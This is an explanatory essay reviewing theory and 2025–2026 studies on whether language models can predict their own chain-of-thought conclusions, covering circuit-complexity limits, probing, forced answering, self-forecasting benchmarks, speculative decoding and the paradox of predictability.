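Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with padding and a number of repetitions proportional to (log n)^d, transformers solve exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits have depth proportional to (log n)^d. Setting d = 1 is enough for the cups, since each repetition can do one round of combining moves in pairs. A looped model could therefore give the final order without writing out intermediate steps. For all fixed values of d together, the solvable problems make up NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. The eligibility-rules problem is in NC only if NC equals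 P, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Looping does not let every model foresee its own answer, because the model can also loop while it writes. If a model loops log n times per token, a single pass can solve only problems in TC1, but its chain of thought can still solve every problem in P. A single pass could always give the final answer only if P equaled TC1. This is a weaker claim than P = TC0, but it is also widely believed to be false.

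### Training a model to skip the writing

Several papers from 2026 study internalization, in which a model first learns to write out its steps and then to reach the answer without them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that this can work for deciding whether the number of ones among k chosen bits is even or odd. A transformer with log2 k layers learns the task in log2 k stages of training, so four layers and four stages are enough for 16 bits. It needs only polynomially many examples, as it would with a written chain of thought. The result doesn't conflict with the depth limit, because this task is in TC0. It shows that gradually removing the steps can teach a model something it would otherwise need far more examples to learn.

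*Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments with finite automata. Four-layer transformers could not learn to simulate an automaton for 15 to 25 steps when trained only on the final states. They succeeded after first learning with written steps and then internalizing them, and in some cases a single layer was enough. The researchers suggest that the network stores the intermediate states side by side across its width instead of computing one per layer. If so, we can't determine how many reasoning steps a model could foresee from its number of layers alone. Width can make up for missing depth when the number of steps is fixed, but under the usual conjectures it can't do so for ever longer sequences of cup shuffles.

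A model that fails to foresee its own conclusions may therefore only lack the right training. We could test this by training the model, in stages, to give its own final answers to many prompts without reasoning first. If it then did poorly on new prompts that normally take it long reasoning, but well on equally unpredictable ones that take short reasoning, a depth limit would be a more plausible explanation.

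Looping also makes the written text a worse guide to how much reasoning the model does. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a looped transformer that performs L steps of a computation for each token it writes. With L = 50, a 1,000-token text represents 50,000 steps, and a reader sees only every fiftieth state. A single pass performs 50 steps, so the model still needs 1,000 passes to reach the end by this method. The construction assumes that the network's memory already contains the input in a suitable form, and Zhou and Lu describe its possible implications for real language models as conjecture.

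### Do learned chains of thought leave TC0?

The argument that P would collapse into TC0 uses models whose reasoning solves problems outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such models exist, but not that training can produce them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* suggests that ordinary training may usually fail to produce them, at least if the model must solve problems longer than those it was trained on.

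In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) used C-RASP, the small programming language based on counting, to describe which procedures a transformer can be expected to carry over to longer inputs. They proved that if a C-RASP program can solve a yes-or-no problem by writing a chain of thought with a fixed vocabulary, the problem is still in TC0. For problems outside TC0, their idealized model of training predicts that a transformer will fail on some inputs longer than its training examples, however long those examples are.

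If a model's reasoning follows such a program, its final answer is in TC0, so some constant-depth circuit can compute the answer without going through the reasoning. The conjecture that P differs from TC0 therefore does not rule out a single-pass shortcut for such a model. The model itself may still be unable to compute the answer in one pass, because the circuit may need more layers or padding than the model has.

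To update the order of the cups, the model has to find the next move in a list that may be longer than any it has seen. In a general computation, it also has to find the latest value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each item in the input its own label, called a signpost, and having the model record changes ("from 1 to 0") instead of just new values. The model can then use the labels to find its place and count the changes to work out the current value. With an unlimited supply of labels, transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, at least in the idealized model of training, so the problem with P and TC0 returns in full.

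Small trained networks behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Six-layer transformers with signposts, trained on lists of length up to 30, could track five shuffled objects through lists about 1.7 times that length, and they did better still when they also recorded the changes. Without either aid, they did not generalize well. Using ordinary numbers in the prompt as signposts also helped three existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

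It's unclear which side of this line current models fall on. A real context window has a fixed length, so a finite set of labels can number everything in it, and models can write such numbers even if no one tells them to. The theorem about TC0 also assumes a kind of training that only resembles what developers do. If a model's written reasoning works reliably on much longer lists of cup moves than it trained on, the model has probably learned something outside TC0. If that's so, no fixed number of layers can foresee where that reasoning ends on every list.

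## How often is the outcome settled before the reasoning is written?

Even if no single pass can predict the end of every chain of thought, a model may still settle most of its everyday answers before it writes any reasoning. How often it does so depends mainly on the question. Researchers can usually find the final answer inside the network from the start when the question calls for recalling a fact, but usually not when it calls for several steps of calculation, at least in small models.

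### Three ways to look for an early answer

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input. To build one, researchers let a model answer many questions with a chain of thought, record a vector for each one from just before the reasoning begins, and train the probe to predict the final answer from that vector. If the probe does well on new questions, the vector contains information about the answer. But the model may not use that information, and it may be unable to state it.

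Forced answering stops a model's reasoning partway, or before it starts, and makes the model answer immediately. If that answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning did not change the outcome. The interruption may itself disrupt the model's answer, which makes outcomes look less settled than they are. Chance matches make them look more settled, since random answers to four-option questions would match a quarter of the time.

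Researchers can also ask the model to forecast its conclusion before it reasons. Only this method tests self-prediction directly. But a model that has already settled on an answer can pass by giving that answer. The forecast is evidence of more than an early answer only if it is closer to the final answer than the model's immediate answer is.

### Before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a historical statement contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from some premises. For each model, the researchers averaged the vectors at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The probe scores a new question by how closely its vector points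 in the direction given by the difference between the two averages.

The table gives the probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random question with the final answer "yes" higher than a random one with the final answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. All figures are averages over the five models.

| Question | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
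|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

On the two tasks where reasoning hardly affects accuracy, the probe predicts the final answer almost perfectly in advance. It does worst on logical deduction, where models seem to work out much of the answer as they write. But the probe still does well on the sport questions, where reasoning helps about as much as it does on logical deduction, so the benefit of reasoning is only a rough guide to how early the answer appears.

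An answer that a probe can read in advance can still change if the reasoning that follows points the other way. Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed. But when they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model.

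The researchers also pushed the models' vectors along the "yes" or "no" direction while the models were reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and more often than a push of equal size in a random direction did. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction therefore influences the answer. But the researchers applied the push at every token of the reasoning, not at the earlier token where the probe had read the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's state before the reasoning decides the outcome.

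Choices of action can also be predicted early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, and in some cases the probes could predict this before the first token of reasoning. Shifting the model's activation vectors along the direction that represents the decision reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of the choices, depending on the model and the test.

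### From recalling a fact to solving a puzzle

A reading method that isn't trained on the answers gives a clearer comparison between types of question. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B 400 questions to answer step by step and kept the 258 it got right. They applied the network's final readout to every layer at every token before the reasoning, and checked whether the final answer was the top word anywhere. They repeated this with a second readout that allows for what the later layers typically do to a vector. As a control, they looked for a plausible wrong answer in the same way. Where the table gives a range, its ends are the results from the two readouts.

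| Type of question | Final answer readable | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 89–92% | at most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 39–43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps of deduction or tracking | 53–63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 5–7% | 16–20% |

Questions with several steps score higher than questions with two facts. This may be because many of the multi-step questions have an answer that already appears in the prompt, like the place where a person ended up after several moves. A network may find it by a shortcut, such as looking up the last place mentioned with that person's name. No such shortcut seems to work for the ordering puzzles, and the model reaches the answer only as it writes.

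These percentages cover only questions that the model answered correctly, which probably favours the easier ones. Zahedi and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses the early answer. Another of their experiments shows that information can be readable at a token where replacing it has little effect on the answer. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" is readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the last token of the prompt. Replacing "Texas" with another state at "Dallas" usually changed the answer to that state's capital, but the same replacement at the last token hardly ever did.

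### Large models on easy and hard questions

Much larger models show a similar contrast. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. At many points in each chain of thought, they used a probe to read the final answer and also forced the model to answer. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated a final answer.

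On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. For 215 of 522 questions, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 had at least 90 per cent confidence in one answer throughout. One of these questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

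On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and Gemini improved at almost the same rate. The slopes of their accuracy curves differed by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The gap between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with average slope differences of 0.227 on GPQA and 0.435 on MMLU.

Even on the hard questions, the answer often came well before the end of the reasoning. On GPQA, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 80 per cent confidence saved half of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. On MMLU, a threshold of 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept the same share of the accuracy.

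### Why school arithmetic looks so different

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that two Qwen 2.5 models almost never reached the answer early in their reasoning. The models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each worked through 200 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. After each step, Garcia cut the reasoning off and asked the model for its final answer. The table shows how often that answer was correct.

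| Reasoning available | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One step | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% |
| Three steps | 27% | 14% |
| All | 56% | 49% |

The number of correct answers after one step was 3.5 per cent of the eventual number for the smaller model and 4.1 per cent for the larger. These percentages are based on about four problems per model, but the upper ends of their confidence intervals are only 8.8 and 10 per cent.

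The results probably differ from those on MMLU mainly because a typical word problem takes several steps, each using the result of the one before, whereas many MMLU questions need only one fact. The form of the answer also matters. The answer to a word problem can be any number, so a vague idea of it doesn't raise the forced-answer score, while a vague leaning towards "yes" is enough to raise a probe's score on a yes-or-no question. An AUC of 0.75 on logical deduction and a forced-answer score of 2 per cent on arithmetic may therefore reflect similar amounts of early progress.

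Model size also matters. In Garcia's experiments, Qwen 2.5 answered 30 per cent of GSM8K problems without any reasoning at 32 billion parameters, compared with 6 per cent at 3 billion. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU the answer was readable earlier in larger models, and that their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance. The GSM8K result therefore describes small models, and the same problems may be much closer to recall for a large one.

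Forecasts of world events fall between the extremes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model's immediate answers with the answer it gave most often after reasoning. The two matched on 67 per cent of the test questions, and on 64 and 56 per cent of two later sets, so they differed on a third or more of the questions. The model stated about the same confidence with and without reasoning, which gave little sign of the change.

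### When does an answer settle for good?

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) asked five reasoning models for a trial answer after every step of their reasoning on difficult mathematics and science problems. Depending on the model, 41 to 52 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. Min and colleagues describe these tokens as written after the model had committed to its answer.

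The model may still change its answer after the first match, though. If the trial answers after five steps are A, C, A, C and A, the first matches the final answer, but the model doesn't settle on A until the fifth step. The figure of 41 to 52 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how much of the reasoning follows the last change of answer. The more informative figure for foresight is the 48 to 59 per cent of the reasoning that came before the model first gave its final answer.

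An answer can also look settled when it is not. Min and colleagues tested a rule that stops the model after three identical trial answers in a row. At that point the answer was wrong in 64 per cent of cases on average, and in 55 per cent of those the full reasoning would have reached the right one. So in about a third of all cases, the model gave the same wrong answer three times in a row but would have corrected it if it had continued.

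Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of each possible answer at each step of the reasoning. Models typically moved suddenly from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55 per cent with little effect on performance. This is consistent with a long stretch of unneeded text at the end, but because the change happens during the reasoning, it isn't evidence that the model could have given the answer at the start.

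Probes and forced answers can also give different results for the same model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an arithmetic task with carries, probes can read the carries from the prompt onwards. But when the model was made to answer during its reasoning, its answer kept changing and usually became stably correct only near the end. A network may therefore contain the parts of an answer long before it can combine them.

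### Predicting success without predicting the answer

Some studies predict whether a model's answer will be correct, rather than what the answer will be. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve mathematics problems with a chain of thought. They balanced each set of problems so that half of the attempts succeeded. The probes predicted success with 60 to 76.4 per cent accuracy from the models' internal vectors before the first token was generated.

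The probes did best on olympiad problems attempted by Llama. But when the researchers stopped Llama halfway through its reasoning on 100 of these problems and asked for the answer, only 28 answers matched those it gave when allowed to finish. The interruption itself explains part of the mismatch, since only 57 matched even when Llama was stopped after 99 per cent of its reasoning. Still, the probe's success rate clearly does not mean that the network already had the answers.

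Recognizing that a problem is hard is often enough to predict whether a model will solve it. A teacher can likewise guess that a pupil will fail a question without knowing what the pupil will write. Afzal and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT, an older language model, only the text of the problem and none of the internal vectors of the model attempting it. BERT predicted success with 53.5 to 69.1 per cent accuracy, so a large part of the signal is in the wording of the problem.

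Difficulty also accounts for much of a result in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025). After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether a model would solve a problem with 76 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.84. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested, solved 85.1 per cent of the easy ones and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would therefore be right 76.5 per cent of the time. The probe did detect more than which group a problem belonged to, because its AUC was still 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. But each group contained two levels of difficulty, which may explain some of that remaining accuracy.

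A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore measures when a model's preference for its own eventual answer becomes stable, whether or not that answer is right. A study of self-prediction needs this measure because the model has to predict what it will say.

### Asking models to forecast their own verdicts

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests models directly with Introspect-Bench, a set of about 800 items in four tasks. In two tasks, the model predicts something about its own output, either the k-th word of a reply or its eventual verdict on an ethical dilemma. The other two work backwards from an output. In one, the model picks which of several similar questions led it to write a given response. In the other, it writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word. Nearly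 every model guessed more than 90 per cent of these words, so that task barely distinguishes between models.

In the k-th word task, the model sees a question and has to name the k-th word of the reply it would normally give, without reasoning first. Accuracy ranged from 38.2 per cent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The meaning of these scores depends on the range of k, which the paper gives as 1 to 10 in one place and 1 to 3 in another. First words are the easiest, because the model can produce one in a single pass anyway and many replies begin the same way. If k runs from 1 to 3, a model that gets 95 per cent of first words, 50 per cent of second words and 25 per cent of third words right would average 57 per cent. GPT-4o's score of 55.8 per cent is therefore compatible with its failure to predict its third word in Binder and colleagues' study.

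The dilemmas come closer to the question of foreseeing a conclusion. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 of them by combining a moral conflict, such as loyalty against truth, with a relationship, a setting and a complication. They kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed strongly. Each dilemma has two options, A and B, and the model under test gave three kinds of probability for them:

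1. In the reasoned condition, it thought the dilemma through step by step and then stated its probabilities. The researchers averaged these over ten runs.
2. In the forecast condition, it learned that it would have to reason about the dilemma later, and had to predict without reasoning what probabilities it would then give.
3. In the immediate condition, it simply stated its probabilities at once.

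To compare them, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution serves as a prediction of another. If p is the reasoned distribution and q the forecast, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p(A) · log(p(A)/q(A)) + p(B) · log(p(B)/q(B)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model ends up giving A a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.03 for a forecast of 0.7 and about 0.19 for an immediate answer of 0.5, so the forecast is better.

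For GPT-5.2, the forecasts were on average much closer to the reasoned verdicts than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues present this result in a chart without exact figures. They conclude that models have access to their own long-term behaviour without simulating it in full.

A simpler possible explanation is that the forecasts are more cautious than the immediate answers. Overconfidence greatly increases the divergence, so a cautious forecast can have a lower divergence without containing any information about the dilemma. Suppose the immediate answer gives A a probability of 0.95 and the reasoned one gives it 0.6. The immediate answer then has a divergence of 0.56, while a forecast fixed at 0.5 for every dilemma has a divergence of only 0.02 on this dilemma. If GPT-5.2's immediate answers tend to be extreme and its reasoned answers moderate, any instruction that makes it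 hedge will bring it closer to its reasoned verdicts. We could check this by pairing each forecast with the reasoned verdict on a different dilemma. If the forecasts still have a lower divergence than the immediate answers, hedging accounts for most of the improvement.

The prompts also differ in ways other than the request for a forecast. The forecast prompt mentions detailed reasoning and tells the model to focus on its own biases and tendencies, while the immediate prompt only asks for two numbers. This difference could lead the model to process the dilemma more thoroughly within the single pass. The researchers' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives this some support. Under the forecast prompt, attention in one late layer was spread more evenly over the text, and copying this attention pattern into the immediate run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the change in the answer. The researchers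 suggest that the wider spread allows a broader analysis of the dilemma, which would help the model answer better but would not necessarily mean that it was predicting itself.

A comparison with other models would help decide between these explanations. Naphade and colleagues made one for the benchmark as a whole and found that, on average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But they don't list GPT-5.2 among the models compared, and they included no pairs of near-identical models to test whether similarity explains the advantage.

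They also tried to find out where the ability comes from. They trained Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its replies to certain prompts. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions like "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never trained on them. The training had linked each prompt to a word, and the model could use that link to answer a new kind of question. Here the model predicts its output by recall, which takes few sequential steps and would not help with a conclusion it has never reached before.

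### What cheap drafts can anticipate

Some indirect evidence comes from speculative decoding, a technique for making language models faster. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in one pass because they are already in the text. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that fails and replaces that token with one from the large model. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) explains that with a six-token draft, one round produces seven tokens if all six pass, because the large model adds another, and one token if none pass.

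The share of drafted tokens that pass, called the acceptance rate, measures how much of the large model's output a cheaper computation can anticipate. If the large model always picks its most probable token, a drafted token passes when it is the same one. When the software samples, the check is random, and the average acceptance rate equals the overlap between the two models' distributions, as *LK Losses* (2026) sets out:

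α = Σ min(q(token), p(token)),

where q belongs to the draft model, p to the large model, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Under sampling, then, the acceptance rate is a test of predicting the distribution, not the particular token.

We can estimate α from the technique's speedup. If each drafted token is accepted independently with probability α, a draft of k tokens yields on average 1 + α + α² + … + α^k tokens per pass of the large model, which is always below 1/(1 − α). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a usual speedup of two to three times. Because drafting also takes time, each pass must yield at least two to three tokens to reach that speedup, so α must be above 1/2 for a twofold speedup and above 2/3 for a threefold one. Under this simple model, a much smaller computation can predict at least half to two thirds of the tokens, given the text before them.

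Most draft models are separate networks, so their acceptance rates measure a form of cross-prediction. Two variants are closer to self-prediction. In *KnapSpec* (2026), the model drafts by skipping some of its own layers. The acceptance rate then measures how often this shallower version produces the same token as the full network, which is related to how early answers settle in the layers. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes multi-token prediction, in which small extra output units draft several tokens ahead from the model's internal vectors. Each unit takes the previous unit's vector as input, so every further token still adds some sequential steps.

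Even when most single tokens are accepted, a long stretch of text rarely is. The probability that a whole draft passes is the product of the rates for its tokens, as *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains. At 80 per cent per token, ten tokens in a row pass about 11 per cent of the time, and fifty in a row about once in 70,000. These figures understate how well a draft might predict the final answer, because two texts can differ in wording and still reach the same answer.

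Even a perfect acceptance rate would not show that a single pass can predict the conclusion. Suppose a large model tracks the five shuffled cups by writing down their order after every move. A small model can work out each new order from the previous one, so the large model might accept all of its drafts. But it reaches the final order only by writing out all the earlier ones, as the large model does.

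## Can a model predict itself by thinking aloud, and what if the prediction changes the outcome?

If a model can write before giving its prediction, it can predict an answer that takes T tokens to reach by writing those T tokens and reporting the result. Suppose a model would normally write two pages of working on a tax question before concluding "yes". When someone quotes the question and asks what the model would conclude, it can write the same two pages, reach "yes" and report that.

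Depth is no obstacle when the model thinks aloud, because each pass has to produce only one token of the working, as in an ordinary run. Finding a property of the answer also becomes easier. In the earlier riddle example, the model settled on the answer too late in the pass to find its second letter. Once the model has written the answer down, the next pass receives it as input at the bottom layer and can use every layer to find the letter.

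The prediction is certain to be right if the software always picks the most probable token and the question doesn't disturb the reasoning. If q(x) is the question that quotes x, the second condition is that

f(q(x), y1, …, yi) = f(x, y1, …, yi)

at every step of the working. A real model may not meet this condition, since it might reason more cautiously when someone asks about its behaviour. If each token has a 99.9 per cent chance of matching, a text of 1,000 tokens matches throughout only 37 per cent of the time, although differently worded texts often reach the same answer. A model with access to software tools could avoid the problem by running a copy of itself on x in a new conversation.

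When the software samples the model's tokens, the simulated run and the real run are independent draws. If the model answers "yes" with probability r, and otherwise "no", the runs agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². For r = 0.9, they agree 82 per cent of the time, whereas always predicting "yes" would be right 90 per cent of the time. To find its most common answer, the model has to simulate several runs and take the majority. It can also estimate r from the share of "yes" answers in N runs, with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N). For r = 0.7 and 100 runs, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and the estimate takes 100 times as much computation as a single answer.

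### Is there a faster way?

Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that no general method of prediction can always be faster than the process it predicts. Lloyd wants to explain why people feel free, but the argument covers any "decider" that a computer can simulate. Suppose every decider must answer yes or no within a time limit T, and silence counts as no.

1. Number all the deciders and all the questions, and put the answers in a table. An invented table might begin like this:

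| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

2. Suppose some method can work out any cell of the table within time T. A new decider could then use it to find decider k's answer to question k, and give the opposite. Its answers to the first three questions would be no, yes and no.
3. The new decider also finishes within time T, so it must have a row in the table. But it differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on. It would even have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

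Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than T. The time hierarchy theorem uses the same construction and gives a similar limit even for methods designed to predict one particular model. These results concern total computation rather than the number of tokens, so a prediction could still use fewer tokens than the reasoning it predicts if each pass did more computation.

Lloyd's proof shows only that a general method for predicting decisions is too slow for some of them. It doesn't support Lloyd's conclusion that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much effort as making it. Lloyd gives a counterexample from a restaurant in Santa Fe, where Lloyd would study the menu for a long time and then always order the same dish, and Lloyd's wife always knew which one.

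Nobody knows how common such shortcuts are. Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that a computer able to run any program can usually reproduce a program's output only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however much time it has. They could not settle this, and they suggest that the set of programs without shortcuts may depend on which computer makes the prediction. The shuffled cups have a shortcut, which is to combine the moves in pairs. A shortcut is often possible for real models too, since Boppana and colleagues could stop DeepSeek-R1's reasoning early with little loss of accuracy.

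### Why predict a model instead of running it?

If predicting an answer takes as much computation as producing it, it is usually simpler to run the model. Prediction is more useful when a real run would have consequences. For example, a model that manages a company's files could work out before acting whether it would delete a folder. It would also have to simulate what it would see along the way, such as the folder's contents, and mistakes about these could change the prediction.

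A simulation can also finish before the real run if it uses faster hardware, because the theorems limit the number of steps, not the number of seconds. Someone screening thousands of prompts may prefer a shortcut that is usually right and takes less compute than simulating each run exactly.

### How a program can contain its own description

A language model can simulate itself without a description of its weights, because it already runs on them. An ordinary program needs its own text to do the same. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows that a program can obtain its own text, even though a program that quoted itself in full would have to be longer than itself. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives a one-line proof.

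Let F(e, x) be any computation that uses the text of a program, e, and an input, x. The theorem guarantees that there is a program z that computes F(z, x) for every x, which means that z applies the computation to its own text. We can construct z as follows:

1. Let S(e, y) be the text of the program we get by fixing the first input of program e to y. Producing this text is a simple editing job.
2. Write a program e that takes two inputs, t and x, and computes F(S(t, t), x).
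3. Let z be S(e, e), which is program e with its own text as its first input. On input x, z computes F(S(e, e), x), which is F(z, x).

The program z stores only a template and rebuilds its full text by inserting the template into itself. If F returns e, z prints its own text.

Kleene's theorem doesn't guarantee that the computation will finish. Let F(e, x) mean "run e on x and add 1 to the result". Then z has to output a number one more than its own output. This causes no contradiction, because z keeps starting new simulations of itself and never outputs anything. A complete self-description is therefore not enough for self-prediction, although *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) bases a formal account of introspection on the theorem.

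*The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) uses that theorem to show that no program can always predict whether other programs will accept their inputs. If such a predictor existed, we could write a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on that text and its input, and does the opposite of the prediction.

### A model told to do the opposite

A language model can defeat a predictor in the same way, and it needs no description of itself if someone shows it the prediction.

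1. The predictor chooses a prediction p, either "yes" or "no".
2. Someone puts p into the model's prompt x and tells the model to give the other answer.
3. The model obeys, so G(x, yes) = no and G(x, no) = yes.
4. A correct prediction would have to satisfy p = G(x, p), and neither "yes" nor "no" does.

The predictor would be wrong however it chose p, even if it had a million layers, unlimited time and a full copy of the model's weights. The model only has to reverse one bit, which takes a single NOT gate. The failure therefore doesn't result from the TC0 bound or any other limit on depth.

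Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability and have discussed it since the 1960s. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to the equation P = not-P, which has no solution. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explains why more time to think doesn't help. To simulate the model, the predictor needs to know the model's input, but that input includes the prediction the predictor hasn't made yet. A predictor that reasoned aloud would alternate between "yes" and "no" for as long as it was allowed to write.

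Most ways of responding to a prediction still allow the prediction to be correct. With two possible answers, a model can respond in four ways: always say "yes", always say "no", agree with the prediction, or contradict it. If the model always gives the same answer, one prediction is correct. If it agrees with the prediction, either one is correct, and if it contradicts the prediction, neither is.

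Rummens and Cuypers think that correct predictions are generally impossible when an action depends on the prediction, and that cases like agreement are exceptions. But if there are k possible answers and we choose at random which one follows each prediction, the probability that no prediction is correct is (1 − 1/k)^k. This is 25 per cent for two answers, about 35 per cent for ten, and below 37 per cent for any number. Real models don't respond at random, but the calculation suggests that dependence alone doesn't usually rule out a correct prediction. If the output is deterministic, a predictor can find any correct prediction by simulating the model once with each possible prediction in the prompt, which takes about kT passes.

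A model that tends to do what it has just predicted will seem good at predicting itself if the prediction is still in its context when it answers. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the prediction and the ordinary answer in separate conversations.

### Keeping the prediction hidden

The paradox disappears if the model can't find out the prediction. Suppose the model is told to contradict the prediction it sees, which is "yes". An observer who writes "no" in a file the model can't read will be right. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The state of the world determines both the revealed prediction P and the answer A, which gives two equations for two unknowns. Requiring P = A adds a third equation, so there may be no solution. The observer's hidden prediction is a third unknown, which can be set equal to A.

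A predictor may even compute the right answer without being able to announce it. In its chain of thought, it can write that it will announce "yes" and that the model will then answer "no". This forecast is correct as long as the model sees only the announcement.

Hiding the prediction doesn't help if the model can work it out for itself. In the version that the philosopher Michael Scriven published in 1965, nobody reveals the prediction, but the predicted system has the same information as the predictor and repeats its calculation. Computing power matters in this version because a model can do the opposite of the prediction if it can simulate the predictor in the time available. If the predictor's calculation takes more steps than the model can carry out, the model can't reliably work out which answer to avoid.

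### Forecasting a probability

Even when the model sees the prediction, a predictor may succeed by giving a probability instead of an answer. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the model will say "yes" with probability p, and the model, after seeing p, says "yes" with probability 1 − p. A forecast of p = 0.5 is then correct, but it does not help in guessing the answer.

Economists studied this problem in the 1950s, because a published forecast can change prices or votes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a 1954 result by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, independently, Herbert Simon. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, at least one forecast satisfies p = R(p). The difference R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because R(0) is a probability, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no probability is greater than 1. Since the difference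 is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and for that p, R(p) = p.

A predictor that can estimate R by simulation can look for this point step by step. Suppose R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If we start with a forecast of 0.2 and keep replacing it with the resulting probability, we get 0.78, 0.43, 0.64 and so on, approaching the consistent forecast of 0.5625. With R(p) = 1 − p, the same procedure alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, but averaging the two gives the consistent forecast, 0.5.

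### When the response jumps

At temperature 0, a model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so R(p) is always 0 or 1. Suppose the model outputs "yes" if the forecast is below 0.5 and "no" otherwise. R then drops from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5, and no forecast is consistent, because any forecast below 0.5 makes "yes" certain and any forecast of 0.5 or more rules it out.

Sampling at temperature 1 allows probabilities between 0 and 1, but it doesn't guarantee that the network responds smoothly to the forecast. The network receives the forecast as text and may respond quite differently to "0.49" and "0.50", so researchers would have to test whether a particular model responds smoothly. Even if it does, a forecast written to two decimal places can take only 101 values, and none may be exactly right. In the example where R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the closest is 0.56, which leads to a probability of 0.564.

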